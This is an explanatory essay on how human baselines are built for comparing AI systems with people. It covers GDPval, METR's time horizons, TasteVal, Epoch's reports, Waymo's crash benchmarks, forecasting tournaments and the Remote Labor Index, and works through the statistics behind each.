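Expert graders are expensive, so OpenAI also trained an automated one. It agreed with human graders 66% of the time, only 5 percentage points less than humans agreed with each other. Its agreement was lower on work by capable OpenAI models, perhaps because it is based on GPT-5 and language models tend to favour their own answers.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, has replaced the human graders entirely. In its version, GDPval-AA, models work on the gold tasks with tools such as web search and a program that runs code. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* explains that for each comparison, one of three AI judges ranks two submissions to the same task, each from a different model. The firm turns the rankings into Elo scores, a system best known from chess. In the usual form, the chance that model A beats model B is

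$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are their scores. A lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 means 91%. The scores depend only on differences, so somebody has to fix one point on the scale.

In June 2026 that point was the human experts' work, which Artificial Analysis set at about 1,000, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. OpenAI lists GPT-5.5 at about 1,494 on that scale, which implies that it would beat the human work 94% of the time. In OpenAI's own test, the same model beat or tied the human work only 84.9% of the time. Differences in tools and settings might explain some of the gap, but it could also mean that AI judges undervalue human work. Ethan Mollick criticised the reliance on AI judges and the unclear basis of the human score, according to Blockchain.News' *GDPval AA v2 Benchmark Faces Credibility Questions*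 (2026).

The current version of Artificial Analysis' benchmark, *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, fixes its scale by setting DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1,600. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1,866, ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1,857, and each score has a margin of error of about 25 points. A 9-point lead would mean winning about 51% of comparisons. These scores are useful for choosing between models, but they can't show whether any model has reached the level of a professional, because the scale includes no human work.

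## Measured human attempts as the baseline

An evaluator can have several people do each task under the conditions the AI system will face, rather than use a single human deliverable as GDPval does. The evaluator then scores every attempt and picks a point in the distribution of scores as the required quality.

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale of such points in *Levels of AGI* (2023). A system is "competent" at a task if it does at least as well as the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "expert" at the 90th, "virtuoso" at the 99th, and "superhuman" if it outperforms everyone. "Expert" refers to performance, so a lawyer with thirty years' experience who works at the 60th percentile doesn't qualify. The percentiles depend on who counts as skilled. For English writing, Morris and colleagues would include any adult who is literate and fluent in English,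 a much easier group to outperform than professional editors.

### How the number of attempts moves the baseline

Finding the 90th percentile directly takes more people than most evaluators can afford, and some use the best attempt they have instead. To see where that attempt falls, suppose that $n$ people, drawn at random from the reference population, each attempt a task once, and let $U$ be the quantile of the best attempt (its percentile divided by 100). The best attempt falls below a level $u$ only if all $n$ attempts do, and each does so with probability $u$. Therefore

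$$P(U \le u) = u^n, \qquad E[U] = \int_0^1 u \cdot n u^{n-1}\, du = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

The better of two attempts is on average at the 67th percentile, and the best of five at the 83rd. Any particular small group can land a long way from these averages:

| Attempts per task | Average percentile of the best | Chance that the best is below the median | Chance that it is above the 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
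| 1 | 50th | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 67th | 25% | 19% |
| 3 | 75th | 13% | 27% |
| 5 | 83rd | 3% | 41% |
| 9 | 90th | 0.2% | 61% |

An evaluator who hires two people for a single task and keeps the better result has a one-in-four chance of setting a standard that most of the population could beat. Using many tasks averages out this luck but doesn't remove the upward shift from keeping the better result.

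If a model is exactly as good as the $n$ people it is compared with, its attempt has a one in $n+1$ chance of being the best. It would beat the better of two people 33% of the time and the best of five 17% of the time. A model that usually loses to the best of five may therefore be as good as a typical member of the group.

The same formula gives the number of people needed to test the higher levels in *Levels of AGI*. An evaluator would need 99 people per task for the best of them to score, on average, at the 99th percentile. No sample size brings that average to the 100th percentile, so calling a system "superhuman" in the sense of outperforming everyone is always an extrapolation.

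The best attempt is also partly luck. If luck accounts for half of the variation between attempts, the person who made the best attempt would, on average, score only half as far above the mean next time. To learn what good people reliably achieve, an evaluator would need repeat attempts, as with the New York teachers' classes.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses human attempts to measure how difficult tasks are. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering and machine learning. In the shortest, people pick a file from a list of four in a few seconds. One of the longer tasks, rewriting a financial program to run 30 times faster, takes about eight hours, and the longest takes 30 hours.

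The researchers collected more than 800 human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The participants were skilled professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR had no human attempts for 21 tasks, so its researchers estimated how long those tasks would take a human.

Each task's difficulty is the geometric mean of the times in the successful attempts. (For two attempts, that is the square root of the two times multiplied together, and it gives less influence to one very slow person than an ordinary average would.) The researchers then ran each model about eight times on every task and fitted a curve, which can be written as

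$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $p$ is the model's chance of success, $t$ is the human time for the task, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance is 50%, so $h$ is called the 50% time horizon. It describes the length of the tasks in human time, and the model itself may finish in a fraction of that.

The best model in the 2025 paper, OpenAI's o3, had a 50% time horizon of about 110 minutes. Newer models have long overtaken o3, but its results show how much the time horizon depends on the required success rate. Time horizons at an 80% success rate were four to six times shorter. A ratio of five gives a $\beta$ of 0.86 and an 80% horizon of 22 minutes. The same curve would put the 95% horizon below four minutes, though Kwa and colleagues consider their data too thin to measure success rates that high. The 50% horizon is therefore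 of little use to an employer who can't tolerate more than one failure in 20.

On the longer tasks, only 286 of 558 human attempts (51%) succeeded, and the researchers left the failures out when they calculated the times. That probably makes hard tasks look quicker than they are. For example, if two people finish a task in one hour and two hours, and three others give up but would have needed eight hours each, the geometric mean is 1.4 hours for the successful attempts and 4 hours for all five. A model that can do this task gets credit for the shorter time, so the omission tends to understate time horizons.

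The human failure rate also affects how to interpret a 50% success rate. The professionals' own success rate on the longer tasks was about 50%, so an AI with that rate roughly matches them rather than doing half as well. Comparing success rates directly would be a useful second baseline if the evaluator knew why people had failed, because someone who gave up when the fee no longer seemed worth it may still have been able to do the task.

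The choice of people to time made an even larger difference. Kwa and colleagues also tested models on a small set of real changes to METR's own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers to make these changes. The models did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted.

If that ratio held for every task, a time horizon of 110 minutes measured against contractors would be 6 to 22 minutes measured against maintainers. The best models' time horizon doubled about every 207 days from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, models would reach any given threshold roughly 16 to 28 months later if the baseline were maintainers instead of contractors. Contractors are the right comparison for a firm that would otherwise hire a freelancer, and maintainers are the right comparison for a firm that wants to replace the engineers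 who know its code. An evaluator could not tell which group a programmer belonged to from their degree or years in the profession.

Kwa and colleagues trust the growth rate more than any single model's time horizon, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks would shift all the models together. But the growth rate can depend on the human times. They applied the same method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems with estimated times for an engineer who has spent a few hours getting to know the code. Time horizons doubled about every 70 days on those problems, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. One explanation they offer is that the estimates understate contractors' actual times most on the easier problems, which would make the later models' progress look steeper.

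A suite whose longest task takes 30 hours can't measure a model that completes nearly everything in it. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on those with higher "messiness" scores, which are based on 16 features such as limited resources or a changing environment. However, they improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks.

### TasteVal's best expert

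*TasteVal* gives people and models unusually similar conditions. It has eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model. The participant, human or AI, only designs the experiments and interprets the results. A separate coding agent, which isn't told whether the participant is human or AI, writes and runs the code, so the participant's own coding speed doesn't affect the result.

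Each attempt is limited to 40 hours of computing on one H100, an Nvidia chip for AI work, and 120 hours of elapsed time. The score compares how much computing two attempts need to reach the same result, which is the weaker of their final results. If the expert needs all 40 hours to reach that result and the model reaches it in 20, the model scores 2.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). This is good evidence that it was more efficient than a typical expert in the group, because its average over up to six runs per task was compared with the best human attempt at each task. If each of the 24 experts did one task, there were three attempts per task on average, and the best of three would be expected to fall at the 75th percentile of such experts. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 1.68, but its interval runs from 0.76 to 3.81, so it may have been less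 efficient than the best expert.

The intervals come from repeatedly resampling the tasks and the runs within them, and they don't fully reflect chance in which experts were recruited. With three random experts on each of eight tasks, the average percentile of the best attempts would typically vary by about 7 points either side of 75. The benchmark scores the newest models, such as Fable 5.1, by comparing them with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, and converting the result into human units. An error in placing Opus 5.0 on the human scale would therefore affect all of their scores.

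The same human attempts can support very different forecasts. Since December 2025, the best models' efficiency relative to the expert has doubled about every 3 months. Their final scores relative to the expert, regardless of how much computing they used, have doubled only every 14.6 months. A policy that takes effect when AI matches experts at research would need to specify whether AI must match their efficiency or their final scores.

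The tasks give quick, clear feedback, an important advantage for AI that much real research doesn't offer. The 120-hour limit may also help the models, because if it runs without a break, they can work for all five days while a person has to sleep. But a run by Opus 5.5 cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's, so equal spending might have widened its lead.

### Epoch's standard for its own staff

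Epoch AI's Automation Reports use what the organisation would accept from an employee as the threshold, so they need no sample of people. In the October test, described by Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, one attempt per task, and no human help.

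The tests grew out of an experiment in February, when Anson Ho, a researcher at the group, tried to hand his own job over to AI. Hong and colleagues report that the AI failed every task, though Ho predicted that this would change by the end of the decade. In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho accepts that the method is subjective but argues that it is underused, because standard benchmarks all seem to have the same problems.

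In October, the two top models averaged 65% on the rubric. The leading closed models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, while open-weight models, which anyone can download, struggled even with that. Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch's graphics and still produced a cluttered chart, but one of Epoch's designers made a clean and simple one when given the same task. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities, yet they also failed Hong's November test.

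The standard requires meeting 100% of the rubric, so a worker who rarely misses any one item can still fail often. If a rubric has ten items and a worker meets each one 95% of the time, independently of the others, the worker meets all ten in only 60% of attempts. At 90% per item the figure is 35%, and at 65% it is about 1%. A modest improvement on each item can therefore turn a system that almost never passes into one that often does.

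These figures also leave open how often Epoch's employees would score 100% on a first attempt. In most offices, a draft goes through comments and corrections before anyone accepts it. If Epoch's staff work that way, the standard describes a finished product, and the models had to reach it in one try. Epoch could measure a human baseline by having employees do the same 11 tasks once and having graders apply the rubric without knowing who produced the work.

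Eleven tasks are too few for a precise estimate. If they were a random sample of Epoch's work, a model that failed all 11 could still do acceptable work on up to about 24% of such tasks, at the 95% confidence level. If Epoch also keeps removing tasks that AI can do, as it did with basic charts, the average could stay well below 100% while AI takes over more of the work.

Fable 5.1 had opposite results in the two tests. On *TasteVal* its estimated efficiency at research was above the best expert's, but at Epoch nobody would have accepted its work unrevised. Someone who fairly summarized the *TasteVal* result as "better than an expert at research" would have mispredicted the Epoch result. Feedback probably explains part of the difference. *TasteVal* participants receive a score after each experiment and can try again, while a designer gets no signal that a chart is cluttered. Epoch also required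 finished work, and *TasteVal* required only the decisions behind it.

### Who takes part, and under what conditions

Human baselines have the same problems as any study that recruits participants. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 of them in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* and found frequent shortcomings in their design and reporting. Drawing largely on survey research and psychology, they recommend that researchers define the population before recruiting, choose a sample large enough for the intended comparison, give people and models equivalent instructions, and publish enough detail for others to judge the result.

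METR's study is large by the standards of the field, yet it has only about seven attempts and three or four successes for each of the longer tasks with human data. If people's times typically differ by a factor of two, an average of three successes is uncertain by a factor of about 1.5. Averaging over dozens of tasks makes the overall time horizon less uncertain, but the evaluator can't say much about any one task.

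Recruiting more people wouldn't correct a biased sample. METR's participants came mostly from leading universities, and *TasteVal* recruited people who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Both groups are probably stronger than their professions as a whole. "The 75th percentile" has a clear meaning only if the evaluator defines the population it refers to. The evaluator can then set quotas, for example for small firms or less famous universities, or give more weight to underrepresented groups.

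Weak incentives make people perform below their ability, and the effect grows with the length of the task. Most people can concentrate for a minute at a fixed fee, but it is much harder to spend a sixth hour on a bug that may have no solution. Paying bonuses for good results helps, as does recording why each attempt ended. An evaluator could measure this effect by offering the bonus to a random half of the participants and comparing the two groups' results.

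Unfamiliar tools have a similar effect. *TasteVal*'s paid reading time prepared the experts for the subject, but they also had to describe their experiments to a coding agent without seeing the code. A practice task before the scored one would reduce that handicap. Equal conditions can also be less like real work. The experts couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results, which allows a clean comparison of human and machine judgement. But a laboratory deciding whether to let a model run experiments alone would want to compare it with researchers who have AI assistance.

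Evaluators who measure human performance still have to decide who may attempt the work, and they usually rely on credentials to do so. METR looked for relevant experience, and *TasteVal* looked for research closely related to each task. Credentials do less damage here than in a baseline that relies on them entirely, because they only determine who is admitted, and the participants' scores then set the standard. If credentialed and uncredentialed workers perform alike, the admission rule hardly affects the result. For example, admitting New York's uncertified mathematics teachers would have left the median about where it was.

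Other rules for admitting participants can change the result drastically, as METR's contractors and maintainers show. A short work sample can check whether participants know this particular kind of work, but the baseline then describes only the people who pass. If a perfectly accurate test excluded the weaker half of an occupation, the median participant would be at the occupation's 75th percentile, and a model that matched this "median professional" would be better than three quarters of the people who do the job.

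## Drivers and forecasters: baselines from outcome records

In a few fields, organisations already record how people's work turns out, so an evaluator doesn't have to recruit a sample and hope it represents the occupation. Police forces log crashes, and forecasting websites store their users' predictions. Both records cover far more people than researchers could hire for a study.

Driving also shows how little a credential can add to a baseline. Nearly all drivers hold a licence, including most of those who crash, so "as safe as a licensed driver" means little more than "as safe as a driver".

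### How Waymo builds its human benchmark

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes a comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. They had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, or about 183 instead of about 1,024. The count includes crashes that were the other driver's fault.

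The percentage comes from

$$R = 1 - \frac{C/M}{b}, \qquad b = \frac{1}{1-u}\sum_k s_k\,h_k$$

where $C$ is the number of Waymo cars in injury crashes, $M$ is the number of miles they drove and $b$ is the human benchmark. To find $b$, Waymo starts with police records for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways. It then divides each city into areas. The human crash rate in area $k$ is $h_k$, and $s_k$ is the share of Waymo's own miles driven there, so a busy district where the taxis spend half their time makes up half of the benchmark. Finally, $u$ is the share of injury crashes that police never hear about, which American regulators put at 32%.

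Both rates count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. The average police-reported crash involves about 1.8 vehicles, so dividing crashes by the miles that all vehicles drove would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

| City | Waymo's miles (millions) | Human injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 1.95 | 0.56 | −71% |
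| San Francisco | 82.4 | 6.71 | 0.67 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 2.49 | 0.86 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.25 | 0.52 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 6.44 | 0.81 | −87% |

The human rates vary much more than Waymo's, so the percentages depend heavily on the choice of human drivers. If Waymo had compared its San Francisco cars with Phoenix drivers, the reduction would have been about 66% instead of 90%.

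The allowance for unreported crashes matters less. Without it, the overall reduction would be about 74%. Waymo makes no such allowance for crashes that set off an airbag or cause serious injury, because nobody has a good estimate of how many go unreported. Its cars still had 82% fewer airbag crashes and 95% fewer serious-injury crashes, so under-reporting can't explain the result.

Chance can't explain the reduction either. If crashes occur independently at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and a count of 183 crashes gives a 95% confidence interval for the reduction of roughly 79% to 85%. The serious-injury figure is based on about 3 crashes, against 58 expected, so its interval is wider, about 85% to 99%. These intervals don't account for any error in the 32%, which Waymo concedes may differ from city to city.

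### Independent checks and criticism

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American insurers, made its own comparison using about 50 million driverless miles. Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The institute counted crashes serious enough to report to the police, whether or not anyone was hurt, so its 68% and Waymo's 82% measure different things. The institute has some connection to Waymo, whose page quotes the institute's chief research officer under the heading of research partners.

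Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Austin was the exception, where Waymo's crash rate was higher than the human rate. The study's data end in 2024, before Waymo opened its Austin service to the public in 2025, so a handful of crashes could have produced that result. Waymo's later figures for Austin are much better, but they count only the more serious crashes.

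Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. Waymo has partly addressed this objection by publishing the list of crashes it counts and the miles it drives in each area, but some of its counting rules still require judgement. For example, it leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police records don't count untouched vehicles either. This rule treats robotaxis and human drivers alike unless robotaxis are unusually likely to make two other cars collide by braking.

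The figures also apply only to conditions like those in which Waymo operates. According to analysts cited by Quartz (2026), the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. Waymo's cities get little snow. Crashes are more common late at night, but the mileage records are annual averages, so Waymo can't match the human benchmark to the hours its taxis work. Vehicle age may also explain part of the gap, since newer cars usually have better safety features and the human benchmark includes many older ones.

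None of these objections looks large enough to reverse the 82% difference on the streets where Waymo drives, but they are good reasons not to apply the figure to rural roads in winter.

### Careful and competent drivers

Waymo's benchmark is the average over all the miles people drive, including those they drive drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead requires ministers to write safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The principles must also aim to make Britain's roads safer overall, and a comparison with the average driver suits that second aim.

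Careful and competent drivers are a higher bar because removing the careless miles lowers the human crash rate. Suppose careless driving accounts for a share $s$ of all miles and is $k$ times as dangerous per mile. If $a$ is the average crash rate, then the careful rate is

$$c = \frac{a}{1 - s + s\,k}$$

If a tenth of miles are careless and six times as dangerous, $c$ is two thirds of $a$. Waymo's average benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles would then fall to about 2.5 for careful drivers. Waymo's cars have 0.67, which is 73% fewer. Careful drivers would be as safe as Waymo's cars only if the careless tenth were about 47 times as dangerous, which is hard to believe, particularly as careful drivers also get hit by other people. Waymo's cars therefore probably beat careful drivers on injury crashes in these cities, but this argument depends on invented values for $s$ and $k$.

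Nobody has good measurements of how often drunk drivers or careful drivers crash. Police may note that a driver in a crash was drunk, but no agency records how many miles drunk people drive without crashing. Waymo judges how well its system avoids collisions in tests by comparing it with a hypothetical careful driver, who is unimpaired and has "eyes on the conflict". It says it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because no records exist of the miles they drive. It has the same difficulty with taxi drivers, who would be a natural comparison for a taxi service.

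Crash data can describe a million drivers well as a group without identifying the best tenth of them. At the benchmark rate, someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would have an injury crash about once every 26 years, so most careless drivers would have a clean record over any period that an evaluator could study.

"Careful and competent" is also partly a judgement about conduct. A self-driving car might have very few crashes over millions of miles and still drive into floodwater that any competent driver would have avoided. Its low crash rate wouldn't show whether it met the standard then.

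### Experts and superforecasters

Forecasters can build a useful individual record in a few months, because one person can answer hundreds of questions. Philip Tetlock, an American psychologist, began collecting such records in the 1980s. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that Tetlock had noticed that respected and highly credentialed analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going.

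Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) analysed more than 80,000 forecasts by 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Doctorates, years of experience and access to classified information made almost no difference to their accuracy. The experts did no better than well-read people from other fields, and simple statistical rules that extended past trends did better than either. The experts did beat undergraduates who had read only a short briefing, so some knowledge helped, but additional knowledge didn't help much, which resembles the pattern for experience in other jobs.

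In 2011, a research agency of the US intelligence services started a forecasting tournament. Tetlock and his colleagues entered a team of thousands of volunteers, and after each year they gave the most accurate 2% the name "superforecasters". Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, in *Superforecasting* (2015), put the correlation between forecasters' accuracy in one year and the next at about 0.65. If accuracy follows a bell curve, the top 2% average 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. A correlation of 0.65 would leave them 1.6 above it the following year, at about the 94th percentile. Some of their success was luck, then, but most of it lasted. (The project also put superforecasters in teams with each other, which probably helped them stay ahead.)

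Forecasters with good records aren't always more accurate than subject specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares superforecasters with specialists in subjects such as climate change and nuclear war. The two groups were about equally accurate on 38 questions about events up to mid-2025. That is too few questions to rule out a moderate difference, but the result suggests that an evaluator could reasonably use either group as the baseline in those fields.

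### How ForecastBench scores people and models

The same institute runs ForecastBench, a test on which people and AI systems predict events that haven't happened yet, so that nobody can have memorised the answers. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, score each forecast with the Brier score,

$$B = (f - o)^2$$

where $f$ is the forecast probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Somebody who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and answering 50% to everything always scores 0.25. If the true probability is $p$, the expected score is

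$$E[B] = p(1-p) + (f-p)^2$$

The first part is the unpredictability of the event, which nobody can avoid. The second is smallest when $f$ equals $p$, so forecasters do best by stating what they believe.

Half of the overall score comes from questions on prediction websites, such as whether people will reach Mars by 2030. The other half comes from questions that software generates from databases, such as whether protests in Niger will increase by 10%.

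In 2024, Karger and colleagues recruited 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters. Members of the public each spent an hour on 20 questions. The superforecasters worked for nine days and could discuss their answers in the second half of that period. The benchmark scores each group's median forecast, and lower scores are better. On 200 questions, the superforecasters scored 0.096, the public 0.121 and the best AI model 0.122, even though the model could see the prediction websites' forecasts.

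The human groups differ in more than skill, since the public had about three minutes per question. The median of a group is also usually more accurate than a typical member. For the average forecast $\bar f$ of $n$ people this follows exactly from the scoring rule:

$$(\bar f - o)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i - o)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i - \bar f)^2$$

The Brier score of a group's average forecast, where lower is better, equals its members' average score minus the variance of their forecasts. If three people forecast 60%, 70% and 95% and the event happens, their scores average 0.084, but their average forecast of 75% scores 0.063. The median forecast usually behaves similarly, so an AI system that matches the accuracy of the superforecasters' median forecast has probably beaten the typical superforecaster.

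### The latest standing of AI systems

By October 2025, several models were forecasting more accurately than the public. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the public's median forecast had dropped from second place to 22nd in a year. Superforecasters still led, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model (lower is better).

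Those scores include an adjustment, because the humans and the newer models had answered different questions. For the database questions, the institute estimates

$$B_{ij} = \alpha_i + \delta_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $\alpha_i$ measures forecaster $i$'s typical error, $\delta_j$ measures the difficulty of question $j$ and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is chance. For the website questions, it takes the difficulty from the accuracy of the websites' forecasts. The adjustment lets a model from 2026 meet people from 2024 through a chain of models that share questions with one or the other. Each link adds some error.

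In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the leading system, from the forecasting start-up Cassi AI, did not differ significantly from the superforecasters (p = 0.41). Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind did not differ significantly from them either. Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on questions from prediction websites.

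Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast*, arguing that it sets constantly improving AI systems against a human baseline frozen in 2024. The company has an obvious interest in the answer, but the complaint is fair. The institute had acknowledged the weakness and planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn.

On questions from prediction websites, entrants in the main competition can see the current market forecast and copy it. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the forecasts it was shown. In August, *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested whether any entrant had beaten the market price. Of those with enough results, 442 did worse than the price, and none did better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. Even the superforecasters had no demonstrable lead. A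 program that repeated the price would be hard to tell from the superforecasters on these questions, so matching them is weak evidence of skill.

Better evidence comes from Metaculus, a forecasting website where professionals and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by about 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot individually. This live contest largely answers the objection about a frozen baseline. Like ForecastBench, it suggests that on ordinary questions about current events, the best AI systems are now roughly level with very good human forecasters and well ahead of the public.

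AI performance on other kinds of forecast is less certain. Policymakers often want to know how one event would change the chance of another, such as how an election result would affect the stock market. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions. The researchers he spoke to in November thought AI systems were still behind top superforecasters.

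### Work without usable records

Driving and forecasting are useful fields for a baseline because outcomes are frequent, everyone is scored by the same rule, and the records include exposure (miles driven or questions answered) as well as failures. Emergency medicine comes close, since hospitals count every visit and many of its consequences.

Much professional work lacks at least one of these. Courts record negligence claims against lawyers, but nobody counts the contracts that lawyers draft without trouble, so an evaluator can't calculate a failure rate. Structural engineers seldom see a building collapse, and a weak design may stand for forty years before an earthquake tests it. There is no agreed way to score the work of designers and architects. Advice is also hard to evaluate because the client sees the result of only one choice. Someone who settles a lawsuit on a solicitor's recommendation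 never learns what the court would have awarded.

When errors are rare, even good records take a long time to yield a useful baseline. Suppose lawyers make serious mistakes in 1% of contracts and an AI system makes them in 0.5%. An evaluator would need about 4,700 contracts from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A lawyer who drafts 100 contracts a year would take 47 years to produce that many. A large firm could pool its records if its lawyers do similar work and someone notices the mistakes.

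### Rare catastrophes and the average

A system's average can look excellent when its worst errors are too rare to have appeared. Suppose people have one fatal crash per 100 million miles. An equally dangerous fleet would average 2.7 fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles, but would have a 7% chance of having none. A fleet would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show, at the 95% confidence level, that it was no more dangerous than people. Updating the software would weaken that evidence, because the earlier miles were driven by a different version. A software flaw can also affect every car in a fleet on the same day, whereas human drivers make their mistakes separately.

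The Brier score has a similar weakness, because errors on rare events barely change it. A forecaster who gives a 0% chance to disasters whose true chance is 1% scores only 0.0001 worse per question on average, which is 1/200 of the gap between the superforecasters and GPT-4.5 in 2025. As an example of forecasters underestimating AI's progress, Alexander says that in the summer of 2026 top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of a short list of famous unsolved math problems, by the end of the year. If an event happens, a 5% forecast of it scores 0.90, almost the worst possible, but in a set of 500 questions that raises the average by less than 0.002.

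In paid work, an AI system that makes fewer errors than people can still do worse if some of its errors cost far more. For example, accountants who make a $1,000 mistake in 5% of jobs would lose an average of $50 per job. An AI system that makes the same mistake in only 1% of jobs, but makes a $10 million error once in every 10,000, would lose an average of $1,010 per job, about twenty times as much. A trial of 500 jobs would have a 95% chance of missing the $10 million error, and the system would then appear five times better than the accountants. Adding more ordinary jobs would reveal the problem only slowly, so an evaluator would do better to test dangerous situations deliberately, as Waymo does when it compares its system with an attentive driver in staged conflicts.

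## Paid freelance projects as the baseline: the Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index uses paid freelance jobs as its baseline. There is no record of how often designers or architects fail, but a client who pays a freelance designer has at least accepted one piece of work. An AI agent (a model that uses software and works through many steps by itself) gets a brief that a freelancer has already completed, and evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would have accepted the agent's work.

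The index has 240 projects with a total price of $143,991. One project is a set of five short 3D animations of a new pair of earbuds, and another is an arrangement of a song for a particular set of instruments. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages are much higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because a few projects were very large.

### Collecting the projects

To build the *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) advertised on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers, and bought samples of past work for $41 each on average. The 358 freelancers who responded submitted 550 projects, most of which failed the checks. Another 33 projects came from people who had published their work elsewhere online. At most 214 of the final 240 projects came from the hired freelancers, so at least 144 of the 358 have no work in the index, although news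 reports often attribute the 240 projects to "358 verified freelancers".

On average, the freelancers had completed 89 jobs on Upwork and earned $23,364 there over 2,341 hours, or about $10 an hour. The projects in the index paid more, roughly $22 an hour. These freelancers differ from GDPval's heavily screened experts. They are the right baseline for a client who would otherwise hire on Upwork, though their low pay may reflect where they live more than how well they work.

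The index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 job categories. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that needs physical labour, a team or, as in tutoring, conversations with the client. They also left out work that takes time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking, and work that evaluators couldn't view in a web browser.

"Remote Labor Index" excluded content writing for a different reason, which was that AI could already do many of those projects. Excluding them makes sense for tracking progress, but it makes the score a worse estimate of how much freelance work AI can do. If writing were a fifth of all freelance projects and a model could do 80% of it, a score of 15.8% on everything else would become about 29% overall. Adding back tutoring and project management would probably lower that figure.

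The human success rate in the index is 100% because the index includes only projects where the freelancer's work was acceptable, which leaves out abandoned jobs and refunds. As with GDPval, nobody knows how often a second freelancer with the same brief would have matched the first. The agents also had to work from the brief alone and were told not to ask questions.

### What a reasonable client would accept

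Three evaluators judge each project, and the majority decides. They are trained workers and subject experts, not the original clients. They read the brief, open the freelancer's files and the agent's, and decide whether the agent's work is unacceptable, is acceptable and satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's did, or meets that standard and is also better overall. The automation rate is the share of projects that get either of the last two verdicts.

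Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics, but an agent could satisfy every item and still deliver a design that no professional would send out. They instead had evaluators judge each deliverable as a whole. If the freelancer's work has a minor flaw, evaluators forgive the same flaw in the agent's.

This standard is close to minimum acceptable quality but somewhat stricter, because the agent also has to satisfy the brief as well as the freelancer did. A client who paid $200 for a logo might be happy with a slightly worse one for $5, but the verdicts don't account for the lower price. The agents also get no chance to revise their work, whereas real clients ask for changes before they reject anything.

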